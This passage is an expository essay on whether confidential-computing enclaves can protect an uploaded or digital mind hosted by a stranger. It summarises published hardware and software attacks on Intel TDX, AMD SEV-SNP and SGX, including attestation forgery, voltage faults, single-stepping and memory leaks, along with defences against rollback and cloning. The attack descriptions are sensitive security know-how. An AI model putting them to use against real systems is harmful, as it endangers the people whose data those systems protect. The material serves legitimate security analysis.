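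Tampering with somebody else's virtual machine is cruder because it is encrypted with a different key, so anything the attacker writes into its control structure decrypts to random noise. But debug mode depends on a single bit, which random noise sets half the time. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a 99.9% chance of at least one success. The host can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original ciphertext. The victim keeps running, and its attestation status looks the same as before.

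TDX has an optional mode, cryptographic integrity, that is stronger than its default. It would stop an attacker who holds one key from tampering with data encrypted under another, so it should keep the attacker from changing a victim's debug bit. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated the debug bit change only in the default mode. But the stronger mode does not stop an attacker from forging a measurement, because the attacker is then altering their own virtual machine with that machine's own key. The forged measurement is the more serious failure for the original, since it happens before the original has decided whether to send anything.

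The parts for one DDRop interposer cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding labour and the original research. The board designs and firmware are public. Earlier DDR5 interposers, like the one in TEE.fail, had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice, but DDRop runs at full speed. Someone has to open the server once to install the interposer, and after that the attacker does everything through software.

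De Meulemeester and colleagues list several kinds of people who might get that access, including data-centre staff, anyone who handles the server in transit, and authorities who can compel it. The stranger doesn't need any of these opportunities, but the list matters even if the stranger is honest, because someone else could have planted an interposer before the server was delivered. That person would also have to take over the stranger's hypervisor and start-up firmware, which is harder but doesn't require another visit.

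DDRop can also make an AMD virtual machine go on using old data, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

### An ownership table left unguarded

Researchers at ETH Zurich have broken AMD's design several times with software alone. They attacked while a server was setting up SEV-SNP. The ownership table can't protect itself until it is complete, so something else has to keep the hypervisor out while the co-processor fills in the table.

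AMD intended two barriers to protect the table while the co-processor sets it up. One was supposed to stop the processor's cores from issuing writes to the table, and the other blocks such writes at the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde found that the barrier at the cores was not working, and they call the resulting attack RMPocalypse. A malicious hypervisor could prepare a write to the table and leave it in a core's cache until the co-processor finished set-up and removed the barrier at the memory controller. The cached write then went through. The table's own protection was active by then, but it checks writes when a core issues them, and the core had issued this one earlier.

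The attacker needs to change only one entry in the table, the one that protects the page on which it is stored. If the attacker marks that page as belonging to the hypervisor, the hypervisor can rewrite every other entry on the page. Those entries protect neighbouring pages of the table, which the hypervisor can then open in the same way, until it controls all 16 gigabytes. According to the researchers' online summary, *RMPocalypse* (2025), a single eight-byte write is enough and always succeeds. The researchers used it to forge attestation and switch on debug mode, among other things, and confirmed the flaw on all three generations of AMD chips that support SEV-SNP.

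The Fabricked attack diverts the co-processor's writes. An AMD server chip consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network called the Infinity Fabric. Routing rules determine whether a read or write goes to memory or to a device such as a network card. The motherboard's start-up firmware, usually called the BIOS, sets the rules for devices and is then supposed to have them locked. AMD's security model treats the BIOS as untrusted, but when Schlüter and colleagues removed the locking step from their BIOS, the co-processor did not detect the omission.

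They also found that the device rules take precedence over the memory rules for writes from the co-processor, even writes intended for memory. So they added a device rule that covered the ownership table's addresses. The co-processor's writes to the table then never reached memory, and SEV-SNP started normally with the table still in the state the host had chosen.

To test whether they could forge attestation this way, the researchers started a harmless virtual machine and saved its measurement. They then started an altered machine and requested a report, which correctly showed a different measurement. After they replaced the altered machine's stored measurement with the saved one, its next report matched the harmless machine's. This worked every time. Each attempt to switch on debug mode again had about an even chance of success, and over 1,006 experiments it took an average of 1.97 tries,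 close to the expected two. The average attack took 1.59 milliseconds.

Some motherboards accept only a BIOS signed by their manufacturer, which would hinder Fabricked. But SEV-SNP also runs on boards that accept any BIOS, and anyone can buy one, as the researchers did.

The Zurich group has published two more attacks that use the Infinity Fabric and need control of only the hypervisor. It calls this family "interconnect corruption attacks" (XCA). In *BreakFAST* (2026), the attacker redirects the co-processor's writes to the chip's configuration settings. In *Staleus* (2026), the attacker makes the co-processor ignore the cores' caches, so that it works with out-of-date data and the cores can overwrite what it stores. Both attacks let the host forge attestation data on the two latest generations of AMD server chips.

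Mior followed in November 2026. As in Fabricked, the attacker diverts the writes the co-processor makes while setting up the ownership table, but here they go to a device the attacker controls, as XCA's *Mior* (2026) explains. The researchers used a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They believe the co-processor reads its values back to check them, and a graphics card can store and return them. Set-up finished without errors, although part of the real table had never been filled in, including the entry that protects the table itself.

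An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. These would not be obstacles for the stranger, particularly as a server for a large mind would probably have graphics cards in it anyway. In the researchers' tests, they switched on debug mode in a protected virtual machine and then read and changed its memory, and all 1,000 attempts succeeded. In a separate test they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. AMD's feature for hiding ciphertext was on and did not help. (Skyfall, which another team disclosed in the same week, lets a host read data from a protected virtual machine.)

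The researchers tested Mior on one chip, an EPYC 9135 from AMD's latest generation. They think the two previous generations may also be vulnerable, but they had no machine from either generation whose BIOS they could change.

No one has shown a start-up attack of this kind on Intel TDX, but this is weak evidence that TDX is safe from one. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to examine how Intel checks its own internal routing but gave up because the mechanism is secret and undocumented. They chose AMD partly because it publishes much more of its code. Google reviewers had earlier considered a malicious BIOS on TDX and found no weakness, though they too complained about the lack of documentation. Schlüter and colleagues had no Arm CCA hardware to test.

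### What updates can repair

| Attack | What the host needs | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | A memory module that misreports its size | Firmware that checks for double addresses at start-up |
| Battering RAM (2025) | An interposer on DDR4 memory | Start-up checks do not stop it; it does not work on DDR5 |
| DDRop (September 2026) | An interposer on DDR5 memory, and control of the hypervisor and BIOS | No update can add the missing freshness to existing chips |
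| RMPocalypse (2025) | Control of the hypervisor | AMD sent fixes to server makers |
| Fabricked (2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | Fixes for server chips dated 26 November to 15 December 2025 |
| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a plug-in device | Co-processor firmware dated 12 August 2026; further firmware planned for December 2026 |

AMD's fixes reach customers as BIOS updates from the server's manufacturer, as SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* article reports for that attack. The stranger running the server decides whether to apply these updates, and one who wants to forge quotes won't install them.

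The original can guard against this by requiring a recent firmware version, because AMD's signing key changes with each firmware update. In the start-up attacks, the host changes the stored measurement but does not obtain the signing key, so the version in the quote should still be correct. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), its bulletin on Fabricked, lists the minimum version a verifier should accept for each processor series. A verifier that follows the list will reject any machine still vulnerable to Fabricked, even if the host has forged everything else.

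This protects the original only against flaws that AMD has already fixed. Schlüter and colleagues reported Fabricked to AMD on 3 August 2025, and the first fix is dated 26 November. In the 16 weeks between, anyone else who had found the flaw could have forged quotes on a fully updated machine, and no version requirement would have caught the forgery. That fix does not prevent Mior, which is a separate flaw. From October 2025 to November 2026, the Zurich researchers published five different ways to forge AMD's attestation data by interfering with the co-processor's access to memory, so there is probably at least one more.

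The original has less to check in the interposer attacks, because a quote has no field that shows whether something sits between the processor and its memory. The Hacker News reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system, so requiring the newest firmware would not have excluded the machine. Intel could perhaps block this route by changing the TDX module to confirm that its page-table writes have arrived, but an attacker could still drop other writes.

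### The original releases its key to the wrong program

Suppose the stranger has a machine on which one of these attacks works. The stranger writes a different program and starts it in a real enclave, where it goes through the same exchange as the loader. Before the hardware signs the quote, the stranger replaces the program's stored measurement with M, the loader's measurement. The original then receives a quote that is genuine except for the measurement, and sends K, the key to the mind, to the stranger's program.

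The result is the same as with a stolen attestation key, but some precautions the original might take work differently. A thief with a stolen key can sign quotes on any computer, while this stranger needs a vulnerable machine each time. But knowing in advance exactly which processor to expect would not help the original, because the quote really does come from that processor, in the stranger's building, running the firmware version it reports. The chip maker also has no leaked key to revoke.

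Asking for a new quote every hour would not help either. The false measurement stays in memory until somebody changes it, so each new quote would contain M again, with a fresh nonce and a valid signature.

The stranger does not have to run the mind, because a short program can sign nonces with the copy's secret key. The original could receive a correct answer to every challenge from a machine that has never run a mind, while its copy is stored decrypted on the stranger's disk.

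## Reading or altering the mind while it runs

Suppose the stranger has no stolen key and cannot fake a measurement. The quote was true, the original sent K to the real loader, and the copy is now running in a genuine enclave. Premise 4, that nobody reads or alters the copy from then on, could still fail, because the host controls the processor's voltage, clock speed and timers, and chooses which programs run beside the enclave. Researchers have attacked running enclaves through each of these.

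### Wrong sums at low voltage

A processor uses less power at a lower voltage, but makes errors if the voltage is too low for its speed. Intel's Core processors had an undocumented setting that let an administrator lower the voltage from software. Murdock, Oswald and colleagues used this setting to attack SGX in *Plundervolt*, and reported the problem to Intel in June 2019.

They briefly lowered the voltage by 0.1 to 0.26 volts. Additions and subtractions still came out right, but some multiplications did not. On one processor, 2,883,520 × 8 gave 6,290,944 instead of 23,068,160, an error in a single binary digit. Early SGX checked its memory for tampering, but the error happened inside the processor before the result reached memory, so the processor stored the wrong number with a valid check value.

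One such error can reveal a private key. In RSA, a common signature method, the private key depends on two large secret primes, p and q. Their product N is public, but working out p and q from N takes far too long. To save time, many programs compute the signature's remainders when divided by p and by q separately, then combine them. If an error corrupts only the remainder for p, the wrong signature still has the right remainder for q, so it differs from the correct signature by a multiple of q but not of p.

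In a toy example, let p = 11 and q = 13, so N = 143. The correct signature is 137, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by p and 7 when divided by q. An error turns the 5 into a 9, and the combined signature becomes 20. The difference is 137 − 20 = 117, and the largest number that divides both 117 and 143 is 13, which is q. Computers can find the largest common divisor quickly even for very large numbers.

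Murdock and colleagues recovered a full-sized RSA key from an SGX enclave using one faulty result, which they caused by lowering the processor's voltage. At first this corrupted both halves of the calculation, so they restored the voltage a third of the way through to keep one half correct. They also recovered a key for AES, the standard symmetric encryption method, in a couple of minutes. A program can block the RSA attack by checking each signature with the public key before releasing it, but many other calculations can't be checked so quickly.

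Programs also multiply to find things in memory. To reach item 500,000 in a list, a program multiplies 500,000 by the size of an item and adds the result to the list's starting address. The researchers wrote a sample enclave that looked up approved software authors in a list of about 530,000 entries. Lowering the voltage made the multiplication go wrong, so the lookup landed outside the enclave, where they had put a false entry. The enclave accepted the false entry, almost always within 100 tries, although its code had no bug. A brain simulator also looks things up in very long lists, so a host might be able to feed it false synapse strengths this way, but nobody has tried.

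Intel's fix was a BIOS update that switched off the voltage setting and a microcode update that made the setting's state part of attestation. A machine derives different attestation keys depending on whether the setting is on or off, so the original can refuse machines that have it on. The setting had no effect on the one Xeon server processor the researchers tried, and Intel now offers SGX only on Xeon processors.

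Murdock and colleagues warned that the processor sends its voltage requests over wires to a separate chip on the motherboard, apparently without authentication, so someone with physical access to the machine could send false ones. Some of the same researchers later did this with a device that costs about $30, and Intel's fix did not stop the attack.

A host could also do this kind of damage without meaning to. Running a chip at a lower voltage saves electricity, but the lowest safe voltage depends on the chip's temperature, its age and small differences between chips of the same model. A host who lowered the voltage to save money might introduce errors into a mind and never find out.

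### Undoing and misdirecting a program's steps

On AMD's servers, researchers found ways to cause much more precise errors in confidential virtual machines, and they did it with software alone.

When a program stores a value, the processor usually puts it in the cache first and copies it to memory later. One old instruction empties the cache without copying its contents to memory. In *CacheWarp*, Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues (2024) interrupted a protected virtual machine just after it had stored a value and ran this instruction. They had first saved any other changes the machine needed. The virtual machine then carried on with the old value.

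Their attack on sudo, a Linux program that gives approved users an administrator's powers, worked by discarding a single write. Sudo normally looks up the identity number of the person who started it and writes the number to a place that initially holds zero, which is also the administrator's number. Without that write, sudo read zero and granted full control.

They could also discard a program's record of where to resume after finishing a subtask, so that it returned to an earlier point with the wrong result. This let them bypass the password check in OpenSSH, the usual program for logging in to a Linux machine remotely.

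Programs keep such records in an area of memory called the stack, and the processor tracks its place there with a number called the stack pointer. A processor core can run two programs at once. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) ran their own program on the same core as a victim program and flipped an undocumented setting that both shared. This moved the victim's stack pointer by an amount they chose, up to 640 bytes. The flaw was present in all five generations of AMD's Zen processors, including fully updated chips of the latest one.

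| What the researchers gained | CacheWarp | StackWarp |
|---|---|---|
| An RSA private key | 28 of 100 attempts | 49 of 100 |
| Remote login without the password | 10 of 10, on the older SEV-ES only | 7 of 10 |
| Administrator's powers | 99 of 100, on the older SEV-ES only | 16 of 20 |
| Control of the operating system's kernel | not attempted | 10 of 10, on a chip without SEV |

The CacheWarp team ran the login and sudo attacks on SEV-ES, the predecessor of SEV-SNP, because it was easier to work with. They expected the attacks to work on SEV-SNP too because the flaw was the same. Failed attempts rarely crashed the virtual machine, so an attacker could try again.

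AMD has fixed both flaws. Its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* attributes StackWarp to inadequate access controls on an internal setting. The researchers reported the flaw on 24 March 2025, almost ten months before it became public. AMD has also announced a feature that keeps the other half of the core idle while a protected virtual machine runs. The quote shows whether this feature is on, so the original could require it. However, the standard Linux hypervisor did not yet support the feature when Zhang and colleagues wrote.

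Neither attack works on Intel's TDX. Intel disables the cache-emptying instruction on machines that use SGX, which TDX depends on, and the StackWarp team looked for a similar setting on a TDX server but found only crashes. However, *Heckler* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) describes a different attack that did work on TDX. The researchers sent false interrupts to protected virtual machines, which then ran code that changed their own data. SecurityWeek reports that they got past authentication and gained an administrator's powers on both AMD's and Intel's designs. Developers have since blocked this attack too.

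The original could avoid some of these attacks by leaving OpenSSH and sudo out of the software it sends, since a hosted mind doesn't need remote login. But the software would still make decisions that a host might want to reverse. For instance, it might reject letters that lack the original's signature. That check ends in a yes or a no, like OpenSSH's password check, and a host with an unpatched flaw of this kind could probably change the no to a yes.

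### Watching one instruction at a time

A host can learn a good deal about a program without decrypting any of its memory. On AMD's servers, the hypervisor can mark one of the virtual machine's memory pages as missing. The next time the virtual machine tries to access that page, it stops and the hypervisor learns which page it was. The host can repeat this to follow the program from page to page.

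For finer detail, the host can single-step the virtual machine, using a timer to interrupt it after every instruction. Counting instructions can then reveal data indirectly. If a program runs three instructions when a secret bit is 1 and two when it is 0, the host can work out the bit from the count. StackWarp and other attacks also used single-stepping to find the right moment to act.

Intel's TDX includes a defence against single-stepping. Each time a virtual machine stops, the TDX module checks whether the machine has run at least two instructions or at least 4,096 clock ticks have passed. If neither is true, the module treats the stop as a possible attack and lets the virtual machine run a random number of further instructions before returning control to the host.

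Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, found two ways around this. The first relies on the clock ticking at a constant rate while the host slows the processor core. They slowed it so much that a single instruction took more than 4,096 ticks, and the module detected nothing unusual. The second way uses a leak in the defence itself. Each extra instruction it runs leaves a trace in the cache, so a host can trigger the defence on purpose and count the instructions.

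They used these methods to recover private keys for ECDSA, the signature method that TEE.fail attacked, from two widely used cryptography libraries. Counting instructions revealed at most the first 16 bits of k, the secret number behind a signature, so they had to combine many signatures, whereas TEE.fail obtained all of k. Intel corrected the timing check in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, and both libraries changed their code. Intel will not block instruction counting, and instead advises programmers to write code whose execution path does not depend on secrets.

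That is manageable for a cryptography library but harder for a mind, because everything a mind thinks is secret. A simulator that saves time by skipping silent neurons would take a different path through its code with every thought, and a host counting its instructions could see how active each part of the brain was. To avoid this, the simulator would have to do the full computation for every neuron at every step. Many artificial neural networks already come close to this, since they perform the same multiplications whatever the input. No one has tried to recover thoughts from instruction counts, and it might be very difficult.

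Wilke and colleagues still recommend enclaves for sensitive work on other people's computers, because without an enclave the computer's owner can inspect the work at any time and with far less effort.

### Skyfall

Skyfall, which a team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in November 2026, reads data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. Whenever such a machine pauses, the processor saves the contents of its registers, which hold the values it is working on. The saved values are encrypted in memory but have to be readable inside the processor when the virtual machine resumes.

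The host deliberately makes the virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has already loaded part of the saved state into its cache, and The Hacker News reports that the data stays there without the usual clean-up. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor predicts where in the cache to look from a short hash of the address, and that two different addresses can have the same hash. The host extracts the data by choosing an address of its own whose hash matches, so that the processor briefly works with the virtual machine's data before it detects the error.

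The researchers recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key, but they made the key easier to recover by changing the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could single-step the machine until the key appeared there. Skyfall can also read a virtual machine's ordinary memory to a limited extent. AMD lists microcode against Skyfall dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send the firmware to server makers in November, so a host who has not installed the update may still be able to use Skyfall.

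### From a short key to a whole mind

Most of these demonstrations recovered a key of a few dozen or a few hundred bytes, while a human-sized mind might take up 10¹⁵ bytes. The mind's size offers less protection than it seems to, because the stranger has had the whole encrypted mind since the original sent the package. The stranger lacks only K, which is 32 bytes long if it has 256 bits.

The loader needs K to decrypt the package. It should erase K afterwards, but decrypting 10¹⁵ bytes at 10 gigabytes per second would take about 28 hours. A host could shorten this by sharing the work among hundreds of servers, but then K would be on all of them. The Skyfall team has already stolen a disk key that did almost the same job as K, and only the contents of the disk would be different. K decrypts the copy as it was when it left home. If the copy regularly saves its state to the host's disk, the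 key to those files decrypts its later states too.

Without such a key, the host would have to read the mind out of memory. Copying 10¹⁵ bytes in a year would take about 32 megabytes per second. ÆPIC leaks data far more slowly than that, but other attacks are faster. Mior opened a virtual machine's memory through debug mode, and XCA reports that Staleus could read and write anywhere in a virtual machine that had passed attestation. The researchers did not try to copy terabytes, but with that kind of access it would probably just take time. A large mind would keep most of its state in graphics processors, which none of these attacks touched. A host who controlled the virtual machine could probably still read that data, because the graphics processors trust the virtual machine connected to them.

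A slow leak can still do harm if the host knows where to look, because the copy's answer to a question may take up only one byte, and a password a dozen. If an artificial mind reasons in words, the host could look for the text. With a simulated brain, the host would first have to work out which neurons mattered, and nobody can yet do that for most thoughts.

A host can cause random damage more easily than anyone can predict its effects. Plundervolt caused such damage in real programs, and a host can also overwrite encrypted memory blindly, or discard writes as in DDRop. Nobody has tested how any of this affects a mind. One slightly wrong synapse among 100 trillion would probably make no difference. But in standard double precision, flipping one particular bit turns 0.5 into about 9 × 10³⁰⁷, and a simulator that added this to a neuron's input could spread nonsense values through the whole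 brain within a few steps. Checking that every number lies in a plausible range would catch the worst errors but not the subtle ones.

The original may most fear a targeted change, such as one that makes the copy loyal to the host. Researchers have shown that a host can write chosen values into a protected virtual machine, and have used this to change ordinary software. Applying this to a mind is an extrapolation, because the host would need to know which values to write, and a belief or a loyalty is presumably spread over a great many connections. But a host who can also read the mind could run copies elsewhere, try different edits on each, and write the edit that produced the behaviour they wanted back into the enclave. The original would still receive valid quotes and correctly signed messages.

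### A leak that nobody can repair

After Plundervolt, updated machines derived new keys, and customers could re-encrypt their secrets. A bank whose signing key leaks can recover in much the same way, by making a new key and telling everyone to reject the old one. The bank is soon about as secure as before, because nobody accepts the stolen key anymore.

Damage to a mind can sometimes be repaired in a similar way. If the original learns that a host has corrupted its copy, it can send another, although the damaged copy's experiences since it arrived may be lost.

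A mind whose full state has leaked cannot be made secret again. The thief has a complete mind with every memory it had when it leaked, including nearly everything the original knew when it sent the copy to the enclave. The thief can run it at any time, even decades later, on any computer large enough, and can pass it on to others. Deleting the copy from the enclave or installing a security update would not prevent this, because the stolen mind does not need an enclave to run. The original can still change its passwords, its friends can stop accepting the copy's old signing key, and the thief will not know what the copy in the enclave experiences after the leak.

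## Rewound and duplicated copies

A host who can neither read nor alter the copy may still be able to run it more than once. An attestation quote does not record how many other enclaves loaded the same program, or whether the state the program then read from disk was the latest. Premise 5, that nobody has rolled the copy back or duplicated it, therefore needs other evidence.

### Five hundred tries at one question

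Suppose the copy saves its encrypted state to the host's disk every night. The loader has also saved K, so the copy can restart without the original's help. The host asks the copy to sign a contract to work unpaid for a year, and the copy refuses. The host then cuts the power, restarts the copy from the previous night's file and rewords the request. The copy has no memory of the first request. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one signature.

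A host could rewind a copy and ask it again until it signs a contract, then keep only that run and forward the contract to the original. When the original sends a nonce, it gets back a valid quote from a genuine enclave. The copy answers using its secret key and remembers being asked once and agreeing. It also counts as unmodified, because each of its states followed correctly from the one before.

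Encrypting the saved state does not prevent this. If the enclave decrypts a file and finds no tampering, that shows only that the same program wrote the file at some point, so last week's file passes as well as last night's. The enclave lost its memory when the power went off, so it has no record of which file came last. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a bank account that holds 300. Its owner sends 100 to one person and 200 to another, restarts the enclave with the first saved state, and has 300 to spend again. *Nimble* (Angel, Basu and colleagues) gives the example of the messaging app Signal, which lets users recover secret data with a short PIN. An enclave limits wrong guesses, but a host who restores the old count after every few guesses can try every PIN.

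### Counters that only go up

The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, which anyone can increase but nobody can decrease. Each time the enclave saves its state, it increases the counter and writes the new number into the encrypted file. After a restart, it compares the file's number with the counter and rejects the file if they differ.

A counter used this way would not have helped the copy with the contract, because last night's file was the latest. The host can repeat everything since the last save as often as they like. To prevent this, the copy would have to increase the counter before reading each request, and record which request the new number belonged to. After a crash, it could then process the same request again, but not a different one.

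The counters Intel once offered with SGX could not have kept up with so many increases. Matetic and colleagues measured 80 to 250 milliseconds for each increase. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) reports 60 milliseconds, which limited a program to about 12 operations a second in its tests. The counters were in flash memory, which wore out after about 1.05 million writes, so a copy that increased its counter once a second would use it up in 12 days.

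The counters were not very secure either. The flash memory was a separate motherboard chip that also stored the machine's BIOS. Matetic and colleagues found that removing the BIOS battery or reinstalling Intel's SGX software deleted every counter. After that, a copy that required its old counter could never restart, while one that accepted a new counter could be rewound.

Intel has since withdrawn these counters. An employee explained on Intel's support forum that they depended on a management engine that servers generally lack. Since servers were the largest market for SGX, Intel dropped the feature on all machines. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) reports that TDX and AMD's SEV have no trusted counters. Intel notes that some cloud companies instead use the Trusted Platform Module, a small security chip found in many computers. Matetic and colleagues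 saw similar limitations in that chip, which in the running case also belongs to the stranger.

### Spreading the counter over several machines

ROTE keeps the counter on a group of assisting machines, which may belong to other people. When an enclave saves its state, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on those machines and waits for enough of them to confirm. After a restart, it retrieves the value from them.

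The group can tolerate f machines under an attacker's control and u machines that don't respond, if its size is

n = f + 2u + 1

The group needs four machines when f = 1 and u = 1. The enclave waits for three confirmations when it saves and three answers when it restarts. Any two sets of three machines out of four share at least two, and at most one of those is dishonest, so at least one honest machine has the latest number and returns it. On a local network, this added only 1 to 2 milliseconds to each save. An attacker who controls at most one machine can defeat ROTE only by resetting the whole group to its initial state.

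Nimble, which researchers at Microsoft and three universities published in 2023, works in a similar way but lets its operator replace machines. It keeps a ledger to which users can only add entries. Several small programs called endorsers, each in its own enclave, hold the latest entry in memory. To check a saved state, an application sends the endorsers a nonce, which they sign together with the latest entry. The application accepts the answer only if a majority signed it. Endorsers have no command for going back to an earlier entry, and any two majorities share at least one endorser, so the host cannot get a majority to sign an old entry.

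An endorser that crashes loses its memory and cannot rejoin. Before new endorsers take over, a majority of the old ones sign their final records and erase their signing keys, so they cannot continue an old version of the ledger beside the new one. The trusted part has about 2,300 lines of code, and the researchers proved its core protocol correct with Dafny. In their fastest set-up, Nimble handled about 50,000 requests a second, nearly all within about 3 milliseconds.

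Angel and colleagues designed Nimble for a cloud company to run, and their threat model excludes physical attacks. If the stranger ran all the endorsers, an interposer that discards writes might be able to roll back the ledger itself, because the latest entry is in ordinary encrypted memory. The original would do better to have friends run the endorsers in different places, though messages would take longer.

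### Two copies at once

A counter can also fail if the host runs two copies side by side. SGX does not limit how many enclaves can run the same program on one machine. They all have the same measurement, and each can decrypt what the others save. *No Forking Way* (Briongos and Soriente, 2023) describes two enclaves that start from the same saved state. The host sends the first two messages to one enclave and the third to the other. Neither enclave has read an outdated file, but their states now differ, and neither has received all three messages.

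Researchers tried running two copies of the enclave in BI-SGX, a program for computing on private data, after adding a counter that other researchers had recommended against rollback. Suppose the counter is at 7. The host lets both copies increase it before either reads it, so both read 9, and each saves different data under that number. When somebody later asks for item 9, the host can choose which version to supply.

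*The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame, Soriente and colleagues, 2026) reports that 14 of 72 SGX applications were vulnerable to cloning, including three that used counters to prevent rollback. Databases had the highest rate, with nearly two thirds of those in the sample vulnerable, because a host can show two users different versions of the same data.

CloneBuster lets an enclave detect clones of itself. The enclave fills part of the processor's cache with its own data and repeatedly times how long the data take to read. A clone runs the same program, so it fills the same part of the cache and pushes out the first enclave's data, which slows the reads in a recognisable pattern. CloneBuster scored up to 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, and it slowed programs by at most 4%. The host can cause a false alarm by filling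 the cache with other data, but this only makes the enclave stop, which the host could do anyway.

CloneBuster detects clones only when they run at the same time on the same machine. This is enough for an uncompromised SGX enclave whose saved data no other machine can decrypt. CloneBuster would not detect a copy that the host had started on another machine with a stolen key.

A simpler defence is for the original to forbid the loader to save K. The original then sends K to one loader with one key pair, and a second enclave can't get it. Every restart needs the original's permission, so the host with the contract would have to ask for K 500 times. The original could also record the number of the latest save and send it with K, which would replace the counter. But if the original is offline when the power fails, the copy can't restart until the original is back online.

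In another approach, by Brandenburger and colleagues, an application's users work together to detect rollback and forking. The copy's friends could do something similar if the copy included a hash of its history so far in every letter. Two friends who compared letters would notice if they were writing to different copies, but they would not learn about a copy that the host hid from everyone.

### Christiano's single timeline

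In *Secure homes for digital people*, Christiano calls protection against rewinding and duplication the "right to a single timeline". No program on an ordinary computer can secure this right alone, because whoever restores the program's memory to an earlier state also resets any count it kept. So he adds a small tamper-resistant device, which only has to sign messages and count.

1. The device holds a secret key and a step number, k. The mind's program knows the matching public key and keeps its own step number.
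2. To give the mind an input x, the host first sends x to the device. The device signs x together with k, then increases k by one.
3. The program checks the signature and compares the signed step number with its own. It processes x only if both are right.

Suppose the copy has reached step 42 when the host asks about the contract. The device signs the request with the number 42, and the copy refuses. The host restores the earlier state and tries a new wording, but the device signs the new request with 43. The restored copy is still at step 42, so its program rejects that request. It will accept only the original request, which leads to the same refusal.

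The host can still run that refusal a thousand times, or on a thousand machines at once. The scheme only prevents the history from changing between runs, so it will not reassure people who count each exact repeat as a separate experience. It also needs arithmetic that gives identical results on every run and no fresh random numbers from outside. Otherwise a repeat might turn out differently, and the host could keep trying for a different answer.

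Christiano allows for deliberate copies. To make one, the mind needs the public key of a second device, signed by a manufacturer it trusts. It then sets up the new copy to obey that device. He notes that a trusted person could do the signing instead, but every new input would then require a round trip.

Christiano's scheme, which encrypts the mind while it runs, also stops the host from removing the signature check. A copy in an enclave relies on the enclave to protect that check, and once the enclave's memory leaks, no device or ledger can stop the host from rewinding the copy.

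### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

Christiano also describes a scheme for simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and reveals either one on request, but never both. A trusted manufacturer gives each device a serial number, n. The two secrets are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1).

At any time the mind has a list of 100 devices for its next step. The host supplies an input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the step after that. The mind hashes all this into a string of 100 bits, outputs the string and waits. For each bit, the host has to get a secret from the corresponding device, the first secret if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1. The mind checks all 100 signatures and only then processes the input.

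A host who rewinds the mind and tries a different input almost certainly gets a different string. On average the two strings differ in 50 places, and at each of these the host needs the secret that the device will no longer reveal. Even one difference stops the second run. The chance that two given inputs produce the same string is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰.

The host can, however, vary the wording of the inputs and the list of new devices until some pair of inputs gives the same string, which takes about 2⁵⁰ attempts. If the host can compute the hash without the mind's help, a computer that makes ten billion attempts a second would need about 31 hours. Christiano mentions that a hash collision would break the scheme, and using 256 devices for each step would make finding one infeasible. But each device works only once, so even with 100 per step, a mind that took one input a second would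 use 8.64 million a day.

Christiano thinks a small quantum computer could probably replace the trusted hardware. It would hold a quantum secret that nobody can copy. Before each step, the mind would require the computer to change the secret irreversibly and prove that it had done so. Christiano gives the scheme at least an 85% chance of working but says it needs new analysis. The scheme would fail against an attacker with a quantum computer large enough to run the whole mind.

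### Backups and deliberate copies

Christiano calls *Secure homes for digital people* a fun cryptography problem and says his "plan A" is for digital people to own their hardware. Some commenters still worked through what the scheme would mean for someone living under it.

A device that signs each step number only once makes backups almost useless. If the host deletes the running mind, a backup from last month is still at last month's step number, which the device will never sign again. The backup can catch up only if somebody has kept every input since then, with its signature, and replays them in order. A hostile host is unlikely to hand these over. Even with a full record, the mind would have to live through the month again, which takes a month at normal speed. If the device is lost or broken, the mind cannot take another step even when its latest state is intact.

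The same commenter considered letting trusted parties revive a backup once they had confirmed the main copy was gone. The revived mind would lose everything since the backup, and the commenter asked whether people would accept being rolled back to who they were ten years ago. Another commenter answered the worry about deletion by arguing that hosts who can't exploit a mind won't bother to run it, and that never being run is better than being coerced.

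Another objection is that a host may not need to rewind the mind. The host could train an AI model on the mind's past inputs and outputs, test different wordings of a request on the model, and give the mind only the most effective one. The scheme would still help, since the host would get only one attempt with the real mind and the model may predict the mind's response badly.

Nimble has a milder version of the backup problem. If a majority of its endorsers crash, nobody can pass off old data as new, but the service stops. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers keep their own records of the latest entries and, after such a crash, ask for a restart from one of them. The operator cannot restart the service this way without the customer's consent.

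Burke and colleagues build that kind of consent into their system, Rebound. They argue that earlier designs treat every rollback as an attack, although administrators often have good reasons to return to an older version. Rebound saves an approved return as a new version. Suppose the copy's save number 57 is corrupted and somebody with authority asks for number 40. A trusted program checks the request against a policy, restores the contents of number 40 as number 58, and records who asked and why in a log that nobody can secretly edit. The counter never goes down, so a host still cannot restore number 40 without approval. The policy can also permanently block particular old saves. They tested Rebound on software releases, where it added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to the build time of complex ones.

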